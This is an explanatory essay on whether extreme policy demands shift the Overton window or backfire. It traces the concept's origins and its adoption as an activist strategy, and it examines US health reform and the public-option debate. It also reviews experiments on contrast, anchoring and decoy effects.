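# Do extreme policy demands move the centre of debate, or do they backfire?

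## What the Overton window is, and what people claim about moving it

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians believe they can support without losing office, at a given time and on a given issue. It is named after Joseph Overton, who developed the idea at a Michigan think tank in the mid-1990s. He meant it to describe the limits on politicians. Activists and commentators have since turned it into a strategy, claiming that arguing loudly for something far outside the window makes a milder reform look reasonable and pass more easily. Critics answer that extreme demands discredit allied moderates, provoke the other side, or lead people to compete to be more radical in a way nobody controls.

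An extreme position here means a policy demand far from what most of the relevant public, or the people who decide, now accept. A demand can be extreme and still be right, as the demand for votes for women once was. The centre of debate is the position that the deciding group treats as the reasonable middle. That group may be a legislature, a ruling coalition or the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. People disagree about whether extreme positions pull this centre towards them.

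### Overton's ladder

Overton was an engineer at Dow Chemical before he joined the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. The Center casts no votes and takes no part in elections, so he needed a way to explain to donors what their money would buy. His colleague Joseph Lehman, later the Center's president, recalled in a Mackinac Center interview that Overton made a cardboard mock-up of a brochure with a sliding window, which proved too expensive to produce. Overton called his idea the window of political possibilities, and his colleagues renamed it after he died in a plane crash in 2003. Marsh, writing in The New Republic, notes that Overton never wrote the idea down himself, so accounts of what he meant have to come from those colleagues, who had an interest in promoting the Center.

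For a given issue, the brochure lined up the possible policies from the most government control to the least. Overton drew the line vertically, with "less free" at the bottom and "more free" at the top, so that nobody would mistake it for left and right. In the Mackinac Center's version for schooling, the bottom policy requires all children to attend federally controlled schools, and the top one is no government policy on attendance at all. Bans on private schools and home schooling sit near the bottom. Charter schools, which take public money but run themselves, come higher up, and vouchers that parents can spend on private schooling come higher still. The window is the band of neighbouring policies that politicians can safely back at a given time. Lehman (2010), in *The Overton Window*, counts a policy as inside the window if officeholders believe they can support it and survive the next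 election, though they may be wrong.

Overton usually used his own state, Michigan, as an example. According to Russell (2006), a politician there in the 1980s could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling but could not seriously contemplate charter schools. By 2006 charter schools were well established. The bottom edge of the window had also risen, so proposing new restrictions on home schooling was now politically risky.

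Lehman has consistently argued that politicians rarely move the window. When the television host Glenn Beck said that they do, Lehman (2009) replied that this was "a rare and special case". In his view, lawmakers usually detect where the window is and ratify it, so policy changes only after society and then politics have changed. In a later article, The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, he added that no single mechanism shifts the window, but that every shift involves persuading the public to prefer, or at least accept, a new policy. Events can greatly speed this up. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most people put up with business closures and travel restrictions that they would have refused a few weeks earlier.

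So in the original account, persuasion moves the window, with help from events. The account does not include the tactic of making one policy look good by proposing a more extreme one alongside it.

### From description to strategy

The advice to move the window by arguing for extreme positions appeared in 2006. That spring Joshua Treviño, a conservative writer who worked at a free-market think tank, presented the window to blog readers as a practical tool. He wrote that an idea climbs through six degrees of acceptance: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. On 9 May a writer on Daily Kos, a blog for progressive Democrats, quoted him at length and argued that Republicans bring radical ideas into public debate, accept some criticism for it, and so make formerly radical ideas look moderate by comparison. The writer said Democrats should do the same, by "crafting arguments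 for extreme positions" and shifting the whole window.

Treviño replied that the post had it "pretty much right". He added that the method creates political possibilities but does not in itself win elections or pass legislation, a caveat that later enthusiasts have tended to leave out. His own example supports this, since school vouchers had been heavily defeated in Michigan even though he counted them as an acceptable idea there by then.

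Overton's idea changed in the retelling. His ladder ranks policies by how much government they involve, while Treviño's ranks a single idea by how widely people accept it. Overton's colleagues don't report him saying that a new policy at the far end of his ladder makes every policy below it one step more acceptable, though this is easy to imagine if the two ladders are confused. Marsh does credit him with advising think tanks to argue for the unthinkable instead of for small changes, but in Marsh's account the argument works because it is cogent and starts an informed discussion.

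The newer version spread anyway. By August 2007 Joe Brewer of the Rockridge Institute, a progressive think tank, was describing on Daily Kos a technique of promoting ideas beyond the fringe so that the old fringe looks tame. He attributed it to Overton but thought it unsound. In Beck's thriller *The Overton Window* (2010), which sold 329,000 copies in six months, a character explains that the plotters put a false extreme at both ends of a choice to make the middle look moderate. The plainest statement of the idea is in an activists' handbook, Beautiful Trouble's *Use your radical fringe to shift the Overton window*. It says the "long, hard way" to move opinion is to argue for what you want until people agree with you, and the "short, easy way" is to amplify people who want something a few notches more radical.

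People also came to use the phrase without reference to elections. Mackinac Center (2025) collected examples about hardcore music and men's footwear, and *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026), a formal model of group membership, defines the window as the set of viewpoints it is socially acceptable to express. The narrower meaning, what politicians think they can support without losing office, is the useful one for asking whether a demand changes policy.

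Someone can accept the Overton window as a description of debate and still reject the strategy of moving it with extreme demands. In Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias calls the strategy a "mutant strain" of a sensible if rather banal idea. Jacobin's *Let's Stop Talking About the "Overton Window"* (2020) makes the same distinction from the socialist left, arguing that nobody denies the range of respectable ideas shifts and that the dispute is over why it shifts and how much that matters. New America's *When Social Movements Write Policy* (2022) goes further, claiming that the window has no support from political science. That was a little too sweeping even then, since experiments on the closely related question of radical groups had appeared two months earlier. But it is fair to say that the strategy became popular long before anyone had tested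 it.

### What the strategy assumes

In an example from Yglesias, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, one group campaigns for $15 over five years, and someone else starts a campaign for $50. For the $50 campaign to help the $15 one the way the strategy is supposed to, five things have to be true.

1. People hear the extreme demand. A legislator who has never come across the $50 proposal cannot compare anything with it. Advocates who think they are moving the window sometimes turn out, as New America puts it, to be isolated from the actual policy conversation.

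2. The demand changes how they judge the moderate option. They might instead dismiss $50 as a joke and go on measuring $15 against the $7.25 they already have.

3. The change favours the moderate option. Here psychology allows for either direction. In a contrast effect, people judge $15 less extreme because $50 stands beside it, much as an absurdly large cinema drink makes the medium look sensible. In an assimilation effect, they judge $15 more extreme because they associate it with $50, perhaps as the first instalment. Survey experiments have measured both kinds of reaction. Outside the laboratory the two camps also fight over which one occurs, since opponents of the $15 campaign have every reason to tie it to the $50 one.

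4. The moderates keep control of what follows. Somebody has to be able to accept $15 and go home. If supporters have come to regard $15 as a betrayal, a legislature that is ready to compromise may find nobody to compromise with.

5. The result is better than what would have happened otherwise. Congress might have passed $15 anyway, or passed it a year sooner without the distraction.

Each of these is plausible enough, but the strategy needs all of them to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones above it held, the whole list would have about a one-in-three chance.

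An extreme demand can still do some good when the list fails. It may persuade people that it is right, which is Overton's own mechanism, or it may serve as an opening bid. Yglesias describes how housing bills often pass in a weaker form after objectors win concessions. But those objectors already agree that more housing makes sense, and he doubts that anyone bargains with people whose underlying idea seems stupid. Advocates often fail to distinguish bargaining from contrast, and disputes over tactical exaggeration in health reform are partly about which one is at work. The difference matters because contrast, if it works, should work even when the extreme proposal is bad and its promoters do not want it.

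Yglesias also asks his readers whether extremism on the other side has ever made its moderates more attractive to them. He says Donald Trump's flirtations with extreme racists made the whole administration look racist to him, rather than making restrictions on immigration look moderate. The question is a good one to put to enthusiasts for the strategy, but a committed opponent's answer is weaker as evidence. The strategy needs to work on people near the middle, who may well react differently.

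### Four possible results

Suppose Congress would have settled on $12 without the $50 campaign. The campaign could then have four results. It causes a shift towards the demand if Congress settles on $14 because of it. It has no effect if Congress still settles on $12. It causes a backlash if opinion, votes or policy move away from the demand because somebody made it, so that Congress settles on $10 or leaves the wage at $7.25. It causes runaway escalation if candidates competing for the same supporters propose ever higher wages and opponents respond by proposing to abolish the minimum wage. Escalation is defined by the moderates who wanted $15 losing control of the outcome, whether the eventual wage is high or low.

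The baseline in every case is $12, the figure without the campaign, rather than the starting figure of $7.25. A rise to $10 would therefore be a backlash, even though it would look like progress compared with $7.25. The date of measurement also matters, because a demand can make its side lose an election and still change opinion a decade later.

How people press a demand is separate from what they demand. An extreme tactic, such as a blockade, property damage or violence, is one that most people find unacceptable whatever the demand. People can petition politely for an end to all animal farming, or block a motorway to demand slightly larger cages. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that radical groups typically have both a radical agenda and radical tactics, and that earlier research had not tried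 to separate the effects. They separated them by varying whether an animal rights group had a moderate or a radical aim, and whether it used peaceful marches or methods such as dousing meat trucks with blood. Without this kind of separation, people who object to a group's tactics may appear to be rejecting its aim.

### Why success stories prove so little

Movements that won nearly always had radicals before the victory, but movements that lost usually had them too, and fewer people tell their story. Even when the timing fits, the cause may run the other way. According to Simpson and colleagues, a radical faction may turn to drastic methods because the moderates are already gaining public support, and moderates may adopt more popular aims to distance themselves from unpopular radicals. Lehman's account of the window suggests that slowly changing values could also make people more willing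 to voice the radical demand and make the moderate reform possible to pass, without either influencing the other. To tell whether a radical demand had an effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it, for example by using an experiment that randomly assigns who hears it, or by looking at similar places where nobody made it.

Beautiful Trouble uses same-sex marriage in the United States to illustrate its advice. Newsday reported that support in Gallup's polls rose from 27% in 1996 to a recent peak of around 70%. Ponnuru argued in National Review that contrast with full marriage helped civil unions, a legal status short of marriage. In his account, Vermont's courts made civil unions thinkable, and the Massachusetts ruling for full marriage made them moderate. The polls fit this account rather well. Persily and co-authors found that hostility to gay marriage rose after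 the court rulings of 2003 and subsided by the summer of 2005, while support for civil unions grew. But Yglesias attributes the same change to patient persuasion, and Good Authority, a political science site, reported that support had risen in every state, whatever its courts had done. Growing sympathy for gay couples would have raised support for civil unions even without the contrast, and we can't observe what would have happened if campaigners had asked only for civil unions.

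## American health reform: does asking for a mile win an inch?

Health insurance in the United States is a better test than same-sex marriage because the moderate and extreme demands are both still unmet, and their supporters have argued openly about whether one helps the other. About half of Americans have private insurance through an employer. The government insures older people through Medicare and many poor people through Medicaid. The Affordable Care Act, which Barack Obama signed in 2010, kept this arrangement but made private insurers accept sick customers and subsidised people who buy their own cover. The moderate demand, a public option, would add a government plan modelled on Medicare that people could choose over a private one. The extreme demand, single payer, would put everybody in one government plan and leave private insurers with a very small role. Bernie Sanders made single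 payer the signature proposal of his 2016 presidential campaign under a friendlier name, Medicare for All, as *Medicare for All Running Down a Dream* recounts.

### Somin's claim and Wilkinson's reply

Two writers in the libertarian movement, neither of whom was campaigning for single payer, stated the disagreement most clearly. In early 2016 Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argued that strong, articulate advocates of an extreme position make moderate reformers look mainstream. In his example, if the public treats open borders as an extreme but legitimate view, opponents can no longer portray modest immigration reform as "unthinkable extremism". Somin limited the claim to advocates who are "intellectually serious" and was not recommending that people feign extreme views. In an earlier post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, he wrote that he does not soften the substance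 of his own views to attract moderates. Brian Doherty repeated Somin's argument about extreme advocates with approval in Reason's *The Libertarian Movement*.

Wilkinson (2016), in *Radicalism as Strategy*, used the Affordable Care Act as a counterexample to what he called the "go for a mile, get an inch" strategy. The Act had conservative origins. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had promoted a similar scheme, and Mitt Romney had carried one out as governor of Massachusetts. The Act's opponents worked hard to show that its supporters secretly saw it as a step towards single payer. If Somin were right, they should have kept quiet about single payer, since the Act looks tame beside it. Instead, they hoped to catch prominent supporters admitting to that aim, and supporters who did have it had good reason to hide it. In Wilkinson's view, the association with single payer made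 a fairly conservative reform look like the beginning of socialism and helped to provoke fierce resistance.

This shows what people with a lot at stake believed would work, and they may have been wrong. They may also have been trying to rouse their own side, without thinking much about the middle. But both camps behaved as if the association did damage, which counts somewhat against the view that contrast is the usual result.

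The public option met the same suspicion. According to *Separated at Birth*, a comparison of American and Canadian reform, it failed in 2009 and 2010 largely because people saw it as a precursor to single payer. *The Irony of Health Care's Public Option* (2021) describes how insurers and medical providers called it socialism whenever it was mentioned. They had a clear financial motive, since a plan that paid Medicare's lower rates could have undercut the insurers and reduced the providers' income. The bill itself was modest, but Jacob Hacker, a political scientist who did much to develop the public option, thinks they fought the plan because of what it could become. In *The Original*, Hacker (2021) admits that some of the plan's supporters had also described it as a back door to Medicare for All.

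### The slippery slope in numbers

Wilkinson thinks asking for a mile to win an inch is an incoherent strategy. People on each side already believe that if they give an inch, the other side will take a mile, so announcing that you want the mile will hardly make them more willing to give the inch.

Suppose policies sit on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers mean a larger role for government. A voter's ideal policy is 50, the status quo is 35, the moderate reform is 55 and the extreme demand is 90. The status quo is therefore 15 points from the voter's ideal, the reform 5 and the extreme demand 40. If the voter dislikes each policy in proportion to that distance, the reform wins easily when judged on its own.

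Now suppose the voter believes that the reform will lead to the extreme with probability p. If the voter accepts the reform, the expected distance from their ideal is 5(1 − p) + 40p, or 5 + 35p. This is below 15 only if p is below 10/35, about 0.29. A voter who puts the risk at 10% expects a distance of 8.5 and accepts. At 40% the expected distance is 19 and the voter refuses, despite liking the reform itself just as much. Voters who especially fear large departures from their ideal will refuse at lower probabilities. If dissatisfaction is the square of the distance, the limit drops to about 0.13.

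Talk of the extreme may therefore make 55 seem closer to the middle, as Somin expects, but it may also raise p. Even if contrast made the voter see the reform as perfect, with a cost of zero, the limit on p would rise only from 0.29 to 0.375. Contrast can do little for a reform that the voter already quite likes, while a modest rise in suspicion can turn the voter against it.

This arithmetic assumes that refusing the reform keeps policy at 35 for good, which voters may doubt. If the extreme could arrive anyway, with probability q, refusing has an expected loss of 15 + 25q. The voter then accepts the reform whenever 35p is less than 10 + 25q. When p and q are equal, the voter accepts at any probability below 1. So a radical movement that merely looks likely to win does not turn this voter against the moderate reform. The voter can turn against it if they believe that the reform itself makes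 the extreme more likely, as the phrase "stalking horse" implies.

A reform can also make the extreme less likely. In a formal model in Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Dynamics of Policymaking* (2016), whatever the parties agree today becomes the status quo that later proposals have to beat. A centrist whose ideal policy is 50 is harder to move to 90 from 55 than from 35, because she is already fairly content with 55. If radicals seem likely to gain power, a far-sighted centrist will therefore accept more reform now, even some that she dislikes, to prevent a larger shift later. For example, if refusing carries a 40% risk of the extreme and accepting carries 20%, policy ends up an average of 25 points from her ideal if she refuses and 12 if she accepts. The paper's historical example is the British Conservatives' decision to extend the vote to part of the working class in 1867, which by one account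 postponed further reform for nearly twenty years.

An extreme demand would then help moderates by posing a threat, rather than by making them look reasonable in comparison. The threat works only if the movement behind it has a real chance of winning. Open borders has no such chance in the United States, so it has little influence as a threat, and voters who judged the risk of moderate reform leading to it realistically would have little to fear. Wilkinson still expects the demand to hurt moderate immigration reformers, either because voters overestimate that risk or because they dislike the reformers' association with open-borders advocates.

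### When the extreme is popular

Wilkinson makes an exception for demands that are fairly popular. Campaigning for the mile can then make its supporters enthusiastic about the inch, and if there are enough of them they may overcome the resistance. Had single payer been more popular, he writes, attacking the Act as a stalking horse for it might have weakened opposition to the Act. When an ideal is wildly unpopular, he thinks it is sensible either to work on making it less unpopular and forget incremental reform for now, or to keep quiet about it and argue for the reform on grounds that people already accept. Different organisations can take different courses. Doherty defends radical demands, but he gives an example that supports Wilkinson. Campaigners for medical marijuana probably gained by not linking it to full legalisation at first.

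It is hard to know how popular single payer was. In a poll from early 2016, about when Wilkinson was writing, KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that half of Americans favoured universal coverage through a single government plan and 43% opposed it, so the idea was not deeply unpopular. However, some people changed their answer after hearing counterarguments, and KFF's *Public Opinion on Single-Payer, National Health Plans, and Expanding Access to Medicare* reports that a national health plan had not won majority support before 2016. Wilkinson's view is therefore better supported for 2010 than for the time he was writing. Anyone applying his exception has to decide whether to measure popularity when people are first polled or after a year of hostile advertising.

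### The public option before and after Medicare for All

Some activists had the contrast strategy in mind from the start. In May 2009 a writer on Daily Kos proposed that progressives talk up complete nationalisation of health services, so that single payer would look moderate and the public option "downright conservative". That year the House passed a bill containing a public option. In the Senate the Democrats needed all sixty of their votes to overcome Republican obstruction, and Joe Lieberman of Connecticut, a moderate friendly to the insurance industry, insisted on dropping it. Hacker recalls that many moderate Democrats also thought the public option went too far.

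By 2020 every moderate candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination backed a public option, and the attacks on it now came mostly from the left. Joe Biden's version went further than the one that had failed, because it would have let workers leave an employer's plan for the public one. It still looked small beside Bernie Sanders's plan, Medicare for All. Hacker puts the moderates' proposals at around $1 trillion in new federal spending over ten years and Medicare for All at around $30 trillion.

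This is the best evidence for Somin's side. In Overton window terms, moderate Democrats came to see a policy they had thought dangerous as safe, while a more extreme policy rose to prominence. Even Yglesias, who dislikes the strategy, concedes in Slow Boring that Biden's health platform would have seemed aggressively liberal in 2012 and that it came to seem moderate largely because of Sanders.

The law did not follow, even though Biden won and his party controlled both houses of Congress for two years. Gusmano and Monheit (2022) write in *Medicare and the Dynamics of US Health Reform Politics* that he and the congressional Democrats largely abandoned both the public option and Medicare for All. In August 2026 a trade-press article, Becker's *A new wording test on 'Medicare for All'*, reported that the Sanders bill was stuck in committee, as in every previous Congress, while a centrist bill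 to add a public option was receiving more attention. Democrats won back Congress in November, and Rovner (2026) reports in *'Medicare for all' is back on the drawing board* that several of their new senators had campaigned on Medicare for All. CBS News' *Midterm wave sets a course for "Medicare for All" fight* (2026) warns that these wins do not guarantee enactment.

Contrast explains little about public support for the public option, which Hacker describes as one of the most popular parts of the Democratic plans in 2009, well before the Sanders campaign. In September 2019, researchers brought 523 voters to Dallas for three days of discussion. *The Irony of Health Care's Public Option* reports that 67% of them favoured letting everyone buy a plan like Medicare before the discussion and 71% did afterwards. A KFF poll reported by BenefitsPRO (2020) found 68% support for a public option and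 56% for Medicare for All. Without the same question asked in 2009 and 2020, nobody can say whether support rose a little, but voters had not been the obstacle, and it was politicians who changed their minds.

Voters' confusion about the plans is another reason to doubt that contrast worked on ordinary voters. Jentleson and Swasey (2026), in *Is Medicare for All a Vibe?*, asked likely voters to explain the difference between Medicare for All, single payer and a public option, and only 12% could. Asked what Medicare for All means, 48% said universal coverage and 12% said a government-run or single-payer system. 37% thought single payer means each person paying for their own insurance. Their employer, the Searchlight Institute, wants Democrats to stop insisting on single payer, so the finding supports its position, but confusion on this scale is hard to attribute to a slanted question. People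 who can't tell two plans apart are unlikely to find one moderate by comparison with the other. If the comparison mattered, it was probably to legislators, journalists and activists who knew the difference.

Other explanations fit even there. The Intercept (2018) reported that enthusiasm for Medicare for All was likely to force health care onto the next Democratic president's agenda, and that centrists had therefore begun to consider what they could offer short of single payer. Senators Tim Kaine and Michael Bennet had already introduced a public option bill. That looks like politicians competing for voters who wanted something large, which is closer to Wilkinson's exception than to contrast. The case for a public option had also improved on its merits. Hacker notes that after 2010 many of the new insurance markets offered few plans, and that most of the non-profit insurers that moderates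 had preferred to a public option failed. Moderate Democrats could have learned from this without Sanders's influence. Obama had also campaigned on a public option in 2008, so the idea was already much closer to the mainstream than the story of a moving window implies.

### Whether you have to mean it

The handbook Beautiful Trouble illustrates its advice with health care, saying that people who want a public option should promote those pushing for single payer. Yglesias objects that arguing for your ideal policy and then settling for a compromise is different from wanting the compromise and pretending to want something more extreme. He considers single payer reasonable but politically difficult, so in health care the two lead to much the same behaviour. Canada and Denmark have it, the United States has a version for older people, and he would vote for it in a referendum. But the handbook's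 advice would equally justify promoting a disastrous policy.

He adds that the theory is popular partly because it spares people an awkward argument with an ally whose plan goes too far. Since nobody thinks their own position is indefensible, he advises donors to demand more rigour from the groups they fund. His argument is convincing on honesty and the quality of policy, but it predicts outcomes correctly only if they depend mostly on persuasion. There is some sign that they do. KFF's *Current and Historical Public Opinion on Medicare-for-All and Other National Health Plan* (2026) puts support for Medicare for All at two-thirds, the highest KFF has recorded, though the figure still changes drastically when people hear arguments from either side.

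The socialist Ben Burgis reaches a similar rule from the other direction. In his Jacobin article on the Overton window, he grants that Medicare for All spurred centrists to draw up intermediate plans. But he thinks radicals should make the unthinkable thinkable in order to achieve it, not to make a halfway measure possible. Huseynova, in *Opening the Overton Window*, quotes him as seeing "little reason to believe" that very unpopular ideas make their moderate versions more popular.

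Sincere radicals are difficult allies for anyone who wants only a partial reform. Sanders told voters that a public option would preserve a system he called "dysfunctional and cruel". Jacobin's *Rejecting the Health Care Trap of the Democrats' Donor Class* (2026) accepts that a public option would improve on the current system but treats a new proposal for one as a ploy to make Democrats negotiate against themselves. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, radicals sometimes do better by refusing a partial reform, because it would satisfy the people whose discontent they will need later. Left-wing Labour members of the British parliament reasoned this way in 1969, when they helped defeat a plan to reform the House of Lords because they wanted to abolish the chamber.

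Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan in November 2026 on the slogan of Medicare for All, but he has proposed keeping private insurance alongside a public plan. Yglesias hopes this will let Democrats treat the slogan as a statement of values instead of a particular bill. If it does, the name will no longer refer to an extreme plan that makes the public option look moderate. Jacobin's *Don't Back Down on Medicare for All* (2026) urges the left to accept no substitute for single payer, arguing that private insurance would undermine support for the public plan. Hacker, who prefers the public option, concedes that it would leave insurers in business with a strong incentive to lobby for keeping it small.

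## Experiments that add an extreme policy to the choice

Researchers can run the same survey with and without an extreme proposal, a comparison they can't make with a real event such as Bernie Sanders's run in the 2020 Democratic primaries. In six such experiments, reported in *Centrist by Comparison*, Gabor Simonovits (2017) randomly chose which respondents saw an extreme policy beside the mainstream ones. He found the contrast effect that the strategy depends on.

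### How the six experiments worked

Every respondent considered a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative policy on an issue in American politics. Some also saw either an extreme liberal policy or an extreme conservative one. In the last two of the six experiments, some saw both.

The experiments formed three studies. For the first and third, Simonovits recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small tasks for pay and where liberals are overrepresented. The second was part of a Stanford University survey that used software from the polling company YouGov. He ran several small studies instead of one large one to make sure the results did not depend on a particular issue or group of people, but this made each experiment less precise.

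Respondents rated how liberal or conservative each policy was. In the first four experiments they also placed their own view on the same scale, so Simonovits could calculate which moderate policy each person saw as closer to their own view. Finally, respondents ranked the policies. Simonovits used only whether they put the moderate liberal policy above the moderate conservative one, because a rank of second means something different when there are three policies instead of two.

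Adding an extreme policy made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist, and more people then preferred that moderate policy to its rival. The size of the effects differed between Mechanical Turk and YouGov respondents. Simonovits could not tell whether this was because the two groups had different politics or because Mechanical Turk users read surveys more carefully.

Respondents' own positions on the scale showed no sign of moving. He compares the extra policies to what framing researchers call repeated weak frames, which earlier work found had little influence on attitudes. So the extreme policy seems to have helped the moderate policy next to it without persuading anyone of the extreme view, whereas Overton expected change to come through persuasion.

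*The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions* (2017) reports three similar survey experiments in Israel. Voters there saw a candidate or party as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared on the same side. This extends the finding to another country and to politicians, but Simonovits, who worked on the earlier experiments, also co-wrote this paper. By late 2026 no independent team appears to have published a replication of the policy experiments, although Simpson and colleagues have run related experiments on activist groups.

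### The range principle

The proposed mechanism comes from the psychologist Allen Parducci, who studied in the 1960s how people sort things into categories such as "small" and "large". According to his range principle, people judge an option by where it falls between the lowest and highest options they have in mind:

judged position = (option − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

If the proposed minimum wages are $8, $10 and $12, the judged position of $12 is (12 − 8)/(12 − 8), or 1, the most extreme value. Adding a $20 proposal lowers the position of $12 to (12 − 8)/(20 − 8), or 0.33, so it now looks cautious even though the wage itself hasn't changed.

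| Wages on offer | Position of $8 | Position of $10 | Position of $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8, $10, $12 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| $8, $10, $12, $20 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| $0, $8, $10, $12, $20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A voter who places herself at 0.4, slightly below the middle, and prefers whichever option seems nearest would choose $10 from the three options and rank $12 last. Once $20 is added, she would rank $12 first, because its position of 0.33 is now the closest to hers.

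Voters with strong views don't switch in this way. Someone at 0.1 prefers $8 to $12 with or without the $20 option, and someone at 0.9 prefers $12 either way. Only people between 0.17 and 0.5 change which of the two they prefer. Simonovits similarly expects no effect in a sample made up entirely of people with extreme views.

The last row of the table shows what can happen when opponents respond with an extreme proposal of their own, such as abolishing the minimum wage. The scale then runs from $0 to $20, and the option nearest to the voter at 0.4 is $8. She originally preferred $10, so the campaign for $20 has led her to choose a lower wage than if neither side had proposed anything extreme.

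The principle also has the awkward implication that a more absurd extreme makes everything else look more moderate. A $50 proposal moves $12 to about 0.10, and a $1,000 proposal moves it almost to zero. People presumably leave out of the range anything they regard as a joke, but the formula doesn't specify where they draw the line. Widening the range also makes the serious options look more alike. A committed supporter at position 1 originally sees $12 as perfect and $8 as a full point away. With $20 on the list, $12 is 0.67 away and $8 is still 1 away, so the supporter has less reason to fight for $12 over $8.

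Parducci's full theory predicts a smaller effect, because people also pay attention to an option's rank. With four wages on offer, $12 is the third-lowest, two-thirds of the way up the ranking. If people give rank and range equal weight, adding $20 moves $12 from 1 to 0.5 instead of to 0.33. The voter at 0.4 still switches to $12, but prefers it by a smaller margin.

### What "no change in preferences" might hide

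The voter in this example keeps her own position at 0.4 while the positions of the policies change. If she had a particular wage in mind, she should not switch. On the original scale from $8 to $12, a position of 0.4 corresponds to $9.60, which is closer to $8 than to $12 whatever other options are added. Stretching the scale moves her ideal wage along with the options, so she still ranks them in the same order.

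The contrast effect should therefore work best on people who know roughly where they stand politically but have no exact policy in mind. That probably describes most voters on most issues, but it is less likely to describe a legislator who has spent years on a bill or an employer who knows what a $12 wage would cost.

It also complicates the finding that respondents' own views did not change. Respondents placed their views on the same liberal-to-conservative scale they used for the policies. If the voter still places herself at 0.4 after hearing about $20, that corresponds to $12.80 on the new scale from $8 to $20. She may now want a higher wage without feeling that her politics have changed. Asking for her ideal wage in dollars would help to settle this, and researchers on anchoring ask questions of that kind.

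### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for a number that people have just seen to pull their own estimate towards it. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) gives an example in which 1,000 pounds may seem a reasonable guess for a giraffe's weight, but can seem unreasonably heavy to someone who has just considered 15 pounds. The paper adds that anchoring also occurs because people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. With wages, anchoring means that hearing $20 raises the wage a person would choose. Contrast is a change in how the person sees $12, and can occur even if the wage they would choose stays the same.

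Anchoring is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (2022) notes that researchers have replicated it in many settings, including judgements about money. The effect can also be large on political questions. In *Attitudes Toward Economic Inequality* (2021), anchoring and a related distortion influenced the pay gaps people called ideal many times more than their political leanings did.

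However, Arceneaux and Nicholson, in *Anchoring Political Preferences*, found that arbitrary numbers had no effect on policy preferences, unlike in many laboratory studies, but that numbers clearly connected to the proposal had strong effects, even when respondents also had cues about where the parties stood. Werner and Zeidler (2025), in *Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs*, gave a representative sample of German voters a figure for government spending in one area. The figure changed their estimates of spending in related areas and some of their policy preferences, but not how they ranked the areas by spending.

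People in the middle also seem easier to anchor, which favours making extreme demands, since that strategy needs to reach moderates. In three studies with 6,767 participants, *The Unthinking or Confident Extremist* found that people with extreme political views were less influenced by anchors that the experimenters supplied, partly because they were more convinced that their own beliefs were superior.

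But a higher preferred number does not guarantee more support for the policy. After a pilot study in April 2024, Schaitberger and Yeung set out a plan in *A living wage vs UBI* to show 2,000 Americans state minimum wages averaging either $11 or $18 an hour, alongside the federal minimum of $7.25. They predicted that people who saw $18 would name a higher ideal wage but worry more about unemployment and be less supportive of having state minimum wages at all. They also expected these people to support other help for the poor less, partly because a high wage proposal in an earlier British experiment had made people more willing to cut welfare benefits. Each participant would see only one of the two averages, so the design tests anchoring and backlash but not contrast.

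### The compromise effect

People choose an option more often when a new alternative turns it into the middle one, which consumer researchers call the compromise effect. For example, an expensive model in a shop helps to sell the one below it. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, linked the effect to people's need to justify their choices, since a middle option is easy to defend.

The compromise effect and the range principle both predict that adding $20 will help $12, but they disagree about other additions. If someone adds $12.50 to a list of $8, $10 and $12, the compromise effect predicts that $12 should gain because it is no longer the highest wage. The range principle predicts very little gain, because the position of $12 falls only from 1 to 0.89. In a list of $8, $12 and $16, $12 is already in the middle, so adding $30 can't make it a compromise, but the range principle predicts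 that its judged position will fall from 0.5 to 0.18. A study that compared near and distant additions could show which mechanism matters more, and so whether campaigners need an extreme demand or only one slightly bolder than their own.

Kaisa Herne brought these ideas to public policy in *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997). She tested the compromise effect along with another kind of decoy, an option that is clearly worse than the one it is meant to help but not clearly worse than its competitor. Simonovits accepts that she found reversals of preference, but he doubts how far the result applies to simpler and more familiar issues, because her respondents chose between highly stylised government programmes described with numbers on several dimensions. Herne (1999) found that both effects persisted when people chose between gambles for real money, so they are not just a product of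 careless answers to hypothetical questions.

Decoy effects have a mixed record outside such settings. Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that the clearly worse decoy usually stopped working when people saw pictures or real products instead of tables of numbers. Voters also rarely see policies presented in tables of numbers. Simonson defended decoy effects that year, but told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) that they sometimes do not occur because other things also influence shoppers.

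### The door-in-the-face request

A negotiator can ask for something large, accept a refusal, and then ask for what they wanted all along. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. In the classic experiment, published in 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week counselling young offenders for at least two years. They all refused. The experimenter then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and half agreed. Among students who were asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed.

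A third group of students helps to separate the effect of this technique from that of contrast. The experimenter described both requests and asked whether they would do either, so they heard the extreme request without refusing it first. In this group 25% agreed to the zoo trip, but with only 24 students in each group, the difference between 17% and 25% could easily be chance. Most of the gain came from the experimenter's apparent concession, which students seem to have felt they should return. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that the technique still worked.

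This concession is often missing in politics. A senator who rejects one group's demand for $50 owes nothing to a different group that wanted $15 from the start. The technique fits better when the same people make both demands and visibly back down from the first, as in ordinary bargaining.

### From a survey to a law

Simonovits's experiments support two of the five assumptions behind the strategy: that an extreme demand can change how people judge the moderate option, and that the change can be in its favour. Participants see the demand on a screen, so the experiments do not test whether people would hear it otherwise. They also do not test whether moderates can keep control afterwards or whether the final policy is better.

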